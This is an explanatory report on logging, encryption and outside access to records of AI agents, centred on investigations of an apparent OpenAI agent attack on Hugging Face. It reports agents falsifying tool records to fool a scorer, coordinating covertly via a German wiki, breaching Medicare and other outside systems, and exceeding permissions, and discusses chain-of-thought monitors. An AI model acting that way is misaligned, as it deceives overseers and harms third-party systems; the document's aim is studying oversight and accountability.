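The Flight Recorder can encrypt the payloads it stores separately from its event records. Each event has its own key because Bindschaedler and colleagues wanted an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand to be able to read only those three.

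The recorder creates the keys with HKDF, a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a new key. The same secret and label always give the same key, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the key to the secret. The procedure is as follows:

1. The company creates one master secret.
2. For each epoch t (a batch of events), the recorder derives an epoch key: K<sub>t</sub> = HKDF(master, epoch number).
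3. For each event i in the epoch, it derives an event key: k<sub>t,i</sub> = HKDF(K<sub>t</sub>, event number).
4. It puts a hash of the payload in the event record, encrypts the payload with the event key, and stores the encrypted payload separately.
5. If an auditor needs to read event 37, the company hands over k<sub>t,37</sub>.
6. The auditor decrypts the payload, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the event record. A Merkle proof then shows that the event record belongs to the anchored log.

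An auditor who has the key for event 37 cannot use it to read event 38. But anyone who obtains the epoch key can repeat step 3 for every event in that epoch, and anyone with the master secret can read the entire log. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore claim selective disclosure only when the company cooperates with the audit and chooses which keys to hand over. If someone forces the company to surrender an epoch key, the scheme does not protect the other events in that epoch.

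Event keys also fail to limit access inside the company if every security engineer has a copy of the master secret. A separate key service should hold the secret and release event keys one at a time.

### Deleting content by destroying its key

Deleting an event record would break the hash chain, but a company can destroy a payload's encryption key to make the payload unreadable without changing the record. The record still contains the same payload hash, so the chain and the Merkle trees still verify. Destroying the key also makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups, which are hard to edit.

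Destroying an event key does not permanently delete a prompt from the Flight Recorder, because the company can derive the key again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the company to destroy or re-encrypt the epoch's key material. But under their formula, the company could also recreate the epoch key from the master secret. To delete one prompt permanently, it would have to destroy both the epoch key and the master secret, after separately saving the keys to everything it wanted to keep.

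That is impractical for a service whose users delete chats all day. A simpler approach would be to give each transcript its own random key, unrelated to any master secret, and delete that key when the transcript expires. At 32 bytes per key, a developer with a million runs a day would add only 32 megabytes of keys a day. But the developer would also have to protect and back up all those keys, and make sure that deleted keys disappear from the backups too. Losing a key by accident would permanently destroy the evidence in its transcript.

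Destroying the key leaves the payload's hash behind. Because the recorder calculates this hash from the readable text, someone could confirm a guess about a short payload, such as a yes-or-no answer, years after the deletion. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each payload before hashing it and storing the number only inside the encrypted payload. This scheme does not affect other copies of the text, such as a prompt a developer has pasted into a debug trace.

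### What the GDPR allows

Two rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit how much of this text a company may keep and for how long. Data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Storage limitation allows a company to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires.

Both rules depend on the purpose, so the company has to decide what each class of record is for. Finding software faults may justify keeping timings and error details for a few days, but it rarely justifies keeping a user's medical questions for a year. Investigating misuse and incidents is a stronger reason to keep transcripts, most convincingly for agents that can damage outside systems, but it is a much weaker reason to keep every chatbot conversation.

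El Yagoubi and colleagues apply data minimisation inside the system too. They count it as a violation if an agent sends a patient's full medical history to another agent that only needs an appointment date, even if no outsider sees the message. They acknowledge that this interpretation is strict. Under it, a debug trace that records the message makes a second unnecessary copy.

A company has to judge in advance which records it is necessary to keep, but it learns which ones an investigation needs only after an incident. "This might be useful one day" is a weak justification under the GDPR, yet OpenAI's records of earlier training runs turned out to matter in just this way. Those records probably contained little personal data, which made them easier to keep. A company can more easily defend keeping transcripts of customers' conversations if it encrypts them, restricts who may open them and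 deletes most of them early. It still has to make this judgement under the AI Act's six-month rule for high-risk systems, because the rule requires logs of relevant events, not every word of every conversation.

The GDPR may still apply to records that use pseudonyms or whose keys have been deleted. A pseudonym is still personal data for a company that can link it back to the customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying a key satisfies the law, since this depends on the jurisdiction, the company's retention policy and whether the remaining metadata identifies a person. Even without the conversation, an entry showing that a named account used a mental health chatbot at three in the morning reveals something private.

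### Machines that export only predefined logs

Most of these protections rely on staff to configure them correctly and leave them in place. Apple took a stricter approach for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers delete a user's data after returning the response and have no general-purpose logging. They can export only logs and measurements whose structure Apple has specified and audited beforehand.

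Apple chose this design to guard against problems like those at Meta and DeepSeek. A new version of an AI service may accidentally start logging private data, and outsiders have no way to notice. Engineers investigating a network problem may record thousands of users' requests. Private Cloud Compute therefore doesn't give administrators a remote shell for running commands on its servers, even in an emergency. The equipment that distributes requests among the servers can't decrypt those requests, so its logs can't expose the prompts.

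Outsiders can check part of this. A user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software from a public list, and Apple publishes the software for inspection. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says the company has released the source code of the program that filters outgoing logs and offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds an accidental disclosure caused by a configuration mistake.

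Meta's similar system for AI features in WhatsApp shows that some debugging is still possible under such rules. According to Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper*, ordinary text logs may leave the protected machine only if they match an approved pattern. The team in charge of each application compiles the list of patterns, and changing it requires a code change and a review. The structured logs can include a request number, the error type and a redacted stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the error occurred. Developers can also run a limited set of diagnostic commands from outside the machine.

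This kind of filter is safer than the one that failed to protect Facebook passwords, which removed data that looked sensitive, let everything else through, and missed data that took another route. When a machine can export only approved messages, a new logging statement exports nothing until someone approves it, so a mistake is more likely to withhold a message from developers than to expose a prompt. Meta does allow unrestricted export while a machine is starting up, before it can receive any user data.

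Crash dumps need the same care because they copy a program's memory at the moment it fails, which can include the prompt it was processing. Google's comparable system, Private AI Compute, rules out administrative access to the work on its protected machines. The security firm NCC Group (2025) examined both administrator access and the export of crash dumps when it reviewed that system.

Private Cloud Compute makes investigations much harder. Apple has no transcript to give anyone, so an investigator depends on whatever the user's device has kept. SimpleMDM, which sells device management software, complains in *Apple Intelligence how secure is Private Cloud Compute for enterprise* that corporate administrators also get no usage reports and no data for their security monitoring tools.

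These drawbacks are tolerable when a model summarises an e-mail for one person, but they would be much more serious for agents that act on other people's systems. If OpenAI had run its ExploitGym agents on machines like Apple's, METR could still have studied the message board and Hugging Face's evidence, but it would have had almost none of the reasoning that explained the attack. Private Cloud Compute's rule therefore works well for debug traces but poorly for agents' transcripts. A company could allow only approved fields into the traces and send encrypted transcripts to a separate store.

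### Who reads which records

Somebody must be able to open that store, and different staff need different parts of it. A reasonable division of access is:

| Reader | Routine access | Access to transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Traces; errors in the event log | Their own test runs; customers' runs only to fix a reported fault |
| Security responders | Event log and traces | Runs connected with an incident |
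| Safety reviewers | Flags and classifier scores | Flagged passages, with more context if needed |
| Customers' administrators | Their own organisation's event log | Their own users' transcripts, if the organisation's policy allows it |
| Automated monitors | New transcripts, including the chain of thought | Continuous, but with restricted output |

AI developers publish outlines of their rules on staff access to prompts. In 2025 OpenAI told API customers that its employees could access their content for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and that contractors could review it for abuse. Anthropic told consumers that its employees could not read their chats by default, except for chats sent as feedback or reviewed to enforce its usage policy. These rules list acceptable purposes, but customers also need to know who approves each use and whether anyone checks it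 afterwards.

A developer can easily overlook its customers' administrators when limiting who reads prompts, because they work for a different company. An employee may ask a workplace AI assistant about an illness or a dispute with a manager, and an administrator with access to every transcript can read the conversation. The developer can reduce this risk by giving administrators only the event log by default and requiring a separate request for transcripts.

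Automated monitors process far more text than any person reads. A monitor that checks an agent's chain of thought for signs of an attack needs access to any private details in it, including those that never appeared in the agent's output. This can still be better for privacy than human review, because the monitor can filter out millions of harmless transcripts without anyone reading them. But the monitor's own logs create another copy of the sensitive material if its alerts quote the suspicious text or its debug trace records its input.

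The company can also apply Apple's rule to the monitor, letting it export only the transcript's number, a category and a severity, much as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does. A reviewer who needs the text would then have to open the original transcript, under the same rules as for any other transcript.

### Approval for exceptional access

During an incident, responders may need hundreds of transcripts that nobody would normally open. Organisations often provide them through break-glass access, an emergency procedure that temporarily gives an administrator very wide permissions. Apple argues that such access is extremely hard to limit while someone is using it. For example, an administrator who copies data from a failing server may accidentally copy users' private data too.

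Separate keys make the limits easier to enforce. The procedure could work as follows:

1. A responder searches the event log for relevant runs, such as all those that contacted a particular server over two days.
2. The responder requests those transcripts by number and gives the incident and the reason.
3. A colleague from another team approves the request.
4. The key service decrypts only those transcripts and shows them in a viewing tool, without giving the responder the keys.
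5. Access ends after a set time, and extending it requires a new reason.

An attack may move too fast to wait for step 3. Responders could then open transcripts immediately and have the colleague review their choice the next day, but even in an emergency they should not get the key to the whole store. The procedure must also make it easy to add runs, or a company with very strict access rules could miss most of the relevant ones, as OpenAI's first selection for METR did.

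Some cloud services, such as Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, ask the customer to approve a support engineer's request before the engineer can open the customer's data. This suits technical support but not investigations of a customer suspected of misuse, who would learn of the investigation and could refuse access.

### A log of who read what

Requiring approval for access does little good if nobody can tell what people opened. In 2019, a KrebsOnSecurity source said Facebook's access logs showed that about 2,000 engineers or developers had made roughly nine million queries for data that included readable passwords. That averages about 4,500 queries each, so most were probably routine work by people or programs with no interest in passwords. The logs recorded the access, but the number of queries doesn't show whether anyone was looking for passwords.

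A Facebook engineer said that the company had found no sign that anyone had intentionally looked for passwords. The claim is plausible but hard to verify, because searching for passwords and searching for a software fault can produce the same log entry. If people must give a reason before opening a transcript, a reviewer can later compare that reason with what they did. For example, an engineer who opens forty conversations to fix one reported fault should be able to explain why.

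The access log is itself an audit-grade event log. Each entry should record the reader, the time, the transcript number, the stated reason and the approver, but none of the transcript's content. The key service is best placed to write the log, because nobody can read a transcript without asking that service to decrypt it. Someone outside the readers' teams should review the entries regularly, and the staff who run the key service should not be able to change them.

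The log should also distinguish people from the agents that work for them. AI now writes most of the code at leading developers, and an employee's coding agent may use that employee's permissions to search logs while debugging. If the entry shows only the employee's name, a reviewer can't tell whether the employee or the agent read the logs. It would be safer to give each agent its own identity, with no access to customers' transcripts unless a person requests it for a particular task.

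## What regulators, courts and outside investigators can obtain

A company's rules on internal access do nothing for a regulator, a court or a victim of an incident. An outsider needs a legal power, a court order or the company's consent. The main routes are:

| Outside reader | Basis | Who must comply | How fast | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National authority in the EU | AI Act, Article 21 | Provider of a high-risk system | On a reasoned request, no fixed deadline | **Event logs only**, with compliance documents |
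| National authority in the EU | AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | **A report, no records** |
| National authority in the EU | AI Act, Article 74 | Provider of a high-risk system | On request | Documentation, training and test data, sometimes source code |
| European AI Office | AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | **A report, no records** |
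| European AI Office | AI Act, Article 91 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Deadline set in the request | Information, **possibly transcripts and reasoning** |
| European AI Office | AI Act, Article 92 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Deadline set in the request | The model itself, for testing |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | **A report, no records** |
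| New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | **A report, no records** |
| Party to a US lawsuit | Discovery | The other side; third parties by subpoena | 30 days to answer, then often months of argument | **Event logs, transcripts and reasoning**, if relevant and proportionate |
| Invited researchers | Agreement with the company | The company, as far as it agreed | As agreed | As agreed |

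### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 21 of the AI Act contains the clearest right to logs. If a national authority gives reasons for its request, the provider of a high-risk system must hand over the automatic logs that Article 12 requires, as far as it controls them. Article 12 lets most providers choose which fields to log, so the authority gets only what the provider decided to record, perhaps years earlier, which may include prompts or only metadata.

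Article 73 requires the provider to report each serious incident, which the Act defines as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider normally has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

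That last rule protects evidence that reporting alone would not. When OpenAI rebuilt its compromised Artifactory server in July 2026, the repair cleared the agents' message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had saved the old server's storage, so the evidence may have survived. A company under attack cannot delay repairs while it writes to a regulator, but it can usually copy its systems first.

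Article 74 lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, see a provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can get the source code only if other checks have not been enough. These materials show how the provider built the system, but not what the system did on a particular day. The EU's general law on market surveillance also lets the authorities demand relevant data and inspect premises unannounced, and these powers could plausibly extend to transcripts. Nobody will know how far the powers reach until the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

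### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Frontier developers mostly deal with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must track and document serious incidents and report them to the office. The article's only deadline is "without undue delay", as Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) attributes deadlines of 15 days, or two days for the worst incidents, to the article, but the deadlines in days for general-purpose models come from the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply.

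OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Under it, a company has two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company must describe the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs behind them, and keep its documentation for five years.

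The code therefore covers content that belongs in a transcript, but the company selects and summarises that content. A report could accurately state that an agent "sought information about the scorer" without showing the regulator that the agent had also recognised the attack as out of bounds. A false report is risky for the company, though, because the AI Office can check it under Article 91.

Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documentation that the Act requires and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That phrase is broad enough to include transcripts and chains of thought, if the Commission can explain why it needs them. The request must state its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.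 Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate. Investigators could then replay an incident, which METR could not do with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office used the first of them within weeks. A legal commentary in Chinese, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed on 29 August that requests for information had gone to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient. The requests concern security, outside evaluation and monitoring of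 model use. The Commission has not said whether it asked for any transcripts.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and most duties apply to providers that place a model on the market. Huxiu calls this a structural gap, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the same doubt about models that escape from a test. However, 122 of the 1,196 transcripts (about 10 per cent) in OpenAI's final selection for METR came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. The AI Office has a much stronger claim to those agents' records, although they are a small and perhaps atypical part of the whole.

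Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported that incident. According to Euractiv, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, in which its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

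Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German programming wiki as a message board. Nolan wrote on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about it, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. They may mean different things by "report", since the AI Office was also in contact with OpenAI about RubyGems without having a formal report.

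### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and victims cannot request them.

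SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

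The Hugging Face attack killed and injured nobody. The fourth category comes closest to applying, since agents falsified tool records. But METR found that they were mainly trying to fool a scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this added little to catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

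New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's law. The main differences for incidents are a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Huxiu describes legislation in Illinois that also names development as a trigger for regulation, although its main disclosure duties begin at deployment.

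Event logs help a company meet a short reporting deadline. If it has recorded the time, model, accounts and systems involved in fixed fields, it can find them within 72 hours, whereas it could hardly read all the transcripts in that time. But none of the three states' incident-reporting duties entitles the recipient to see the log on which the company based its report.

### Twenty million conversations

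US courts can obtain much more. During discovery, when the two sides of a civil case exchange evidence, each can request any stored data that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The rules do not distinguish event logs from transcripts or exempt a model's reasoning.

In the copyright case between news publishers and OpenAI, the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million users' ChatGPT conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered 20 million, drawn from the consumer conversations it had kept from December 2022 to November 2024, and the publishers accepted. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case.

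Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce the whole sample of ChatGPT conversations. Conversations without copied text could still matter, because OpenAI's fair use defence depended partly on what people normally do with ChatGPT. In December she refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Both judges relied on three protections for users: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, OpenAI would first remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could read the sample.

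These protections are incomplete. A conversation can identify someone through its subject even without a name, and the users had not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read it. The order came almost two years after *The New York Times* sued. Discovery is therefore far too slow to help contain an incident, but it can reach records that no regulator has publicly obtained. The sample contained prompts and outputs, so the judges did not have to decide whether hidden reasoning must be produced, but a plaintiff harmed by an agent would have a good argument that the agent's reasoning is relevant.

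The judge also refused to let the party holding the records decide which ones were relevant. OpenAI kept that choice, at least at first, when it invited METR and Redwood to study the Hugging Face attack.

### METR and Redwood's terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on 29 July 2026 that two METR employees and one Redwood employee would work at OpenAI's offices for two days, later extended to six. OpenAI set the period they would study, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later.

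The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how far the intrusion went, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company had responded. METR took no payment, apart from the free computing credits it used for the analysis.

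METR had published its own proposal for such investigations the day before the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR wanted, most of which it did not get:

| METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct incidents | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit |
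| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, since training was out of scope |

METR accepted in that proposal that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts quickly. The work at OpenAI fits the description of a narrower investigation, but a full one has not followed.

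OpenAI could also redact anything in the report that was not already public, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, saying the others would reveal intellectual property, so METR had to paraphrase or drop the rest. OpenAI commented on several drafts and sent its last redactions and edits two days before publication.

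According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This is useful because it tells readers whether there is a gap, even if they cannot learn what is in it. But some of the noted redactions prevent readers from checking METR's findings. METR first calculated that resets had erased 7.5 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the message board, then lowered its estimate to between 3 and 4 per cent. OpenAI redacted METR's reasons for believing that the first figure was too high.

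METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

### Was it independent?

The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Nolan that an independent investigation was impossible on these terms. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. The wreckage comparison is somewhat too strong, since OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the main model, and an encrypted model can in principle be examined later. David Krueger, who studies AI safety at the University of Montreal, objected more generally that METR's access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", and that METR therefore has to consider how its criticism will affect its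 future work.

A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted to the web forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted companies to give a neutral party editorial independence and as much access as US air accident investigators have, with a law requiring it if necessary.

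OpenAI called the work "an independent investigation of model alignment issues" in its blog post and, in its technical report the same day, a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour that informed the company's own analysis. The second description is more accurate, because METR could not ask why staff let the test continue on 27 June and so was assessing the agents, not the company. METR did reach its own conclusions, some of them awkward for OpenAI, such as the falsified tool records and a different explanation of the agents' motives. OpenAI also widened METR's access twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data.

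OpenAI's own publications leave a similar gap. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that the technical report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from models or employees. The accompanying blog post does quote more than a dozen fragments of the agents' reasoning. These illustrate OpenAI's account, but readers can't use them to test it because OpenAI chose the fragments and most are only a sentence or two long.

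### Requests from Congress

On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and 28 other members of the House asked OpenAI to publicly release the logs of the incident and answer 23 questions by 24 August. One question asked for the agents' reasoning traces or a detailed account of what they showed.

The letter did not define "logs" and requested the reasoning separately, so OpenAI could have read the word as meaning only system records or as including every transcript. An event log of the attack might take up a few gigabytes and need some names and addresses redacted. The transcripts contain credentials and private data from Hugging Face, as well as working methods for breaking into software. Publishing them in full would have been dangerous, but that is a weak reason for refusing to show them to Congress in confidence.

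OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It referred to its conference presentation, its blog post and the reports by METR, Hugging Face and the maker of Artifactory. Two days later, Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs, and wrote that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute. The letter set a new deadline of 15 September and listed what OpenAI had left unanswered:

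- how often its models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing
- in which earlier tests someone had disconnected the monitoring
- how the company had classified the models' risk, when, and who had decided
- how many times in the past year an internal model had exceeded its permissions
- whether OpenAI had told the police or any government agency
- the exact task prompt and scoring incentives
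- what had happened to the stolen credentials and data

Only the prompt would have to come from a transcript. Most of the other answers are counts, dates, names and decisions, which a good event log or an ordinary company file would contain. OpenAI could have provided them without disclosing private conversations or chains of thought, so privacy and trade secrets explain little of this refusal, unless OpenAI had not kept the records and could not count the events.

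Anthropic received a similar letter after its own incidents. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), the company did not release its logs either and answered most of the questions only in part, including how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers.

A congressional committee can compel answers by issuing a subpoena, but an individual member cannot. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September and demanded answers to 16 questions and a wide range of documents by 1 October. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its report. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, wrote in Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging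 Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that Congress should obtain all the incident reports and technical findings, especially for the days METR could not examine, between the end of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery of it.

Representative Pat Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November, and they did. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas after it convenes in January 2027. By then the records of the first message between agents will be almost eight months old, so lawmakers will depend on what OpenAI has preserved.

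### Incidents that outsiders learned of late

Somebody outside the company has to know about an incident before they can make any of these requests. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

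The delay was at least two months. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline are much shorter, but either would have started only when the developer discovered the incident or had good reason to believe it had occurred. A company that does not review its agents' transcripts may take months to reach that point without missing a deadline. Neither state's law requires the developer to tell the victim, and a small breach of a foreign portal would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident.

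Australia's data breach law places the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that holds the personal information. Here that was the victim, which had not noticed the breach and so could not report it. The portal's access logs may have recorded the agent's requests in June, but the requests would have looked like those of an unknown visitor. OpenAI was best placed to link them to its agent. A useful duty would therefore require the developer to notify the owner of any outside system that its agents have entered without permission, and to send the times, addresses and accounts involved. The owner could then search its own logs before they expire. The notice needs only event records, so the developer could send it within days.

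Outsiders sometimes find the records without legal power. Nolan reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of researchers, studied the German wiki's public edit history and found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents over about two months. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The agents stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI addresses, which suggested to the researchers that the company had found out. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Independent researchers also exposed the RubyGems incident. In both cases the evidence was on a third party's server, so OpenAI could not control who read it.

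### How aviation handles its recorders

Critics of OpenAI's terms often point to air accidents. Large aircraft have two recorders that resemble the two main classes of AI record. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, much like an event log. The cockpit voice recorder stores what the crew said, which is as private and revealing as a transcript.

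| | US air accident | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the records | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB); the airline must preserve them until it takes custody | OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope | The NTSB | OpenAI, by agreement with METR |
| The company's role | Contributes technical experts under the NTSB's direction | Selects the data, answers questions and redacts the report |
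| Who decides what to publish | The NTSB, within limits set by law | OpenAI, for anything not yet public |

The NTSB routinely publishes flight data in its case files. By law it may not release the cockpit voice recording, but it publishes the parts of the written transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. A party to a lawsuit can obtain more only if a judge has reviewed the material privately and decided that a fair trial requires it. International rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation similarly give investigators unrestricted control of the recorders and require authorities to protect the recordings from other uses unless the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations.

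Pilots accept a microphone in the cockpit partly because aviation restricts publication of the recordings. An AI developer similarly has a reason to keep fewer chains of thought if any it keeps might be published. Aviation still gives investigators full access, whereas OpenAI's arrangement restricted both publication and investigators' access.

The comparison with aviation has limits. A crash is hard to hide, whereas a developer may be the only one who knows that its agent entered another company's system. Regulators specify what a flight recorder must record and what it must survive, but there are no equivalent requirements for agents. Agent records can also be much longer. A cockpit voice recording lasts only hours, while METR's investigators needed AI agents to get through the transcripts of one attack. A public investigator of AI incidents would need a budget and technical staff as well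 as legal powers.

### Staged access

A legislature could give outside investigators this kind of control without opening every transcript at once. The event log would come first and the content later, on stated grounds. For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the stages might be:

1. **Within days:** the developer hands over the event log for the period, the names of the systems its agents reached, and a complete list of the transcripts, with an identifier, hash, date and model for each, including any it has deleted.
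2. **On stated grounds:** the investigator selects transcripts from the list and gives a reason, such as "every agent that contacted Artifactory between 8 and 13 July".
3. **Without further grounds:** the investigator also draws a random sample from the remaining transcripts.
4. **After a serious incident:** the investigator gets all the related transcripts with their reasoning, including earlier training runs, in a secure room if necessary.
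5. **For the public:** the investigator decides what to publish, after hearing the developer's objections about personal data, trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws.

This order saves time because event logs are small and structured, so a regulator can start on them while the company is still assembling the transcripts. The order also protects people who had nothing to do with the incident, because the investigator opens their conversations only if a logged event leads to them. The developer can enforce that limit by encrypting each transcript with a separate key. Companies would also find it harder to refuse the first stage, the request for event logs, on grounds of privacy or intellectual property. Most of the items on Casar's list that OpenAI left unanswered belong to that stage.

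The main objection is that the developer defines the event types and so decides what goes into each class. It can leave the decisive fact in the transcripts, which the investigator needs a reason to search. That reason may itself be in the transcripts, as with the few OpenAI agents that considered warning a human.

This has already happened in milder forms, without any sign of bad faith. OpenAI first gave METR a selection of transcripts that missed most of the relevant activity. In the copyright case, it wanted to select the relevant conversations itself. It also treated the wiki incident as similar to cases it had already disclosed, so a separate announcement seemed unnecessary.

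The random sample in the third stage is a partial answer. If 700 of 20,000 agents had joined an attack and the event log showed no sign of it, a random sample of 100 agents' transcripts would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of the 700. If only one agent had misbehaved, the chance of including it would be 0.5 per cent. Sampling can therefore expose a developer that hides widespread misbehaviour, but it is unlikely to reveal a single damaging run.

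The rare cases need other safeguards. The law could define the classes by type of record, so that a developer cannot move a tool call into the restricted class because it is embarrassing. A judge or another neutral person could settle disputes within days. If a listed transcript is missing without a valid deletion entry, the investigator could presume that it was unfavourable to the developer. US courts can already tell a jury to presume this about electronic evidence that a party destroyed to keep it from the other side.

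Employees are another check because they may know of records that the list omits. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and that twenty House Democrats then asked it to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on new models until independent oversight exists. OpenAI says the dismissals concerned the handling of sensitive information.

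The AI Office could try staged access without a new law, at least for models on the EU market. An Article 91 request must specify the information wanted, and the office could first ask for the event log and the full list of runs, then name the transcripts it wants to read.
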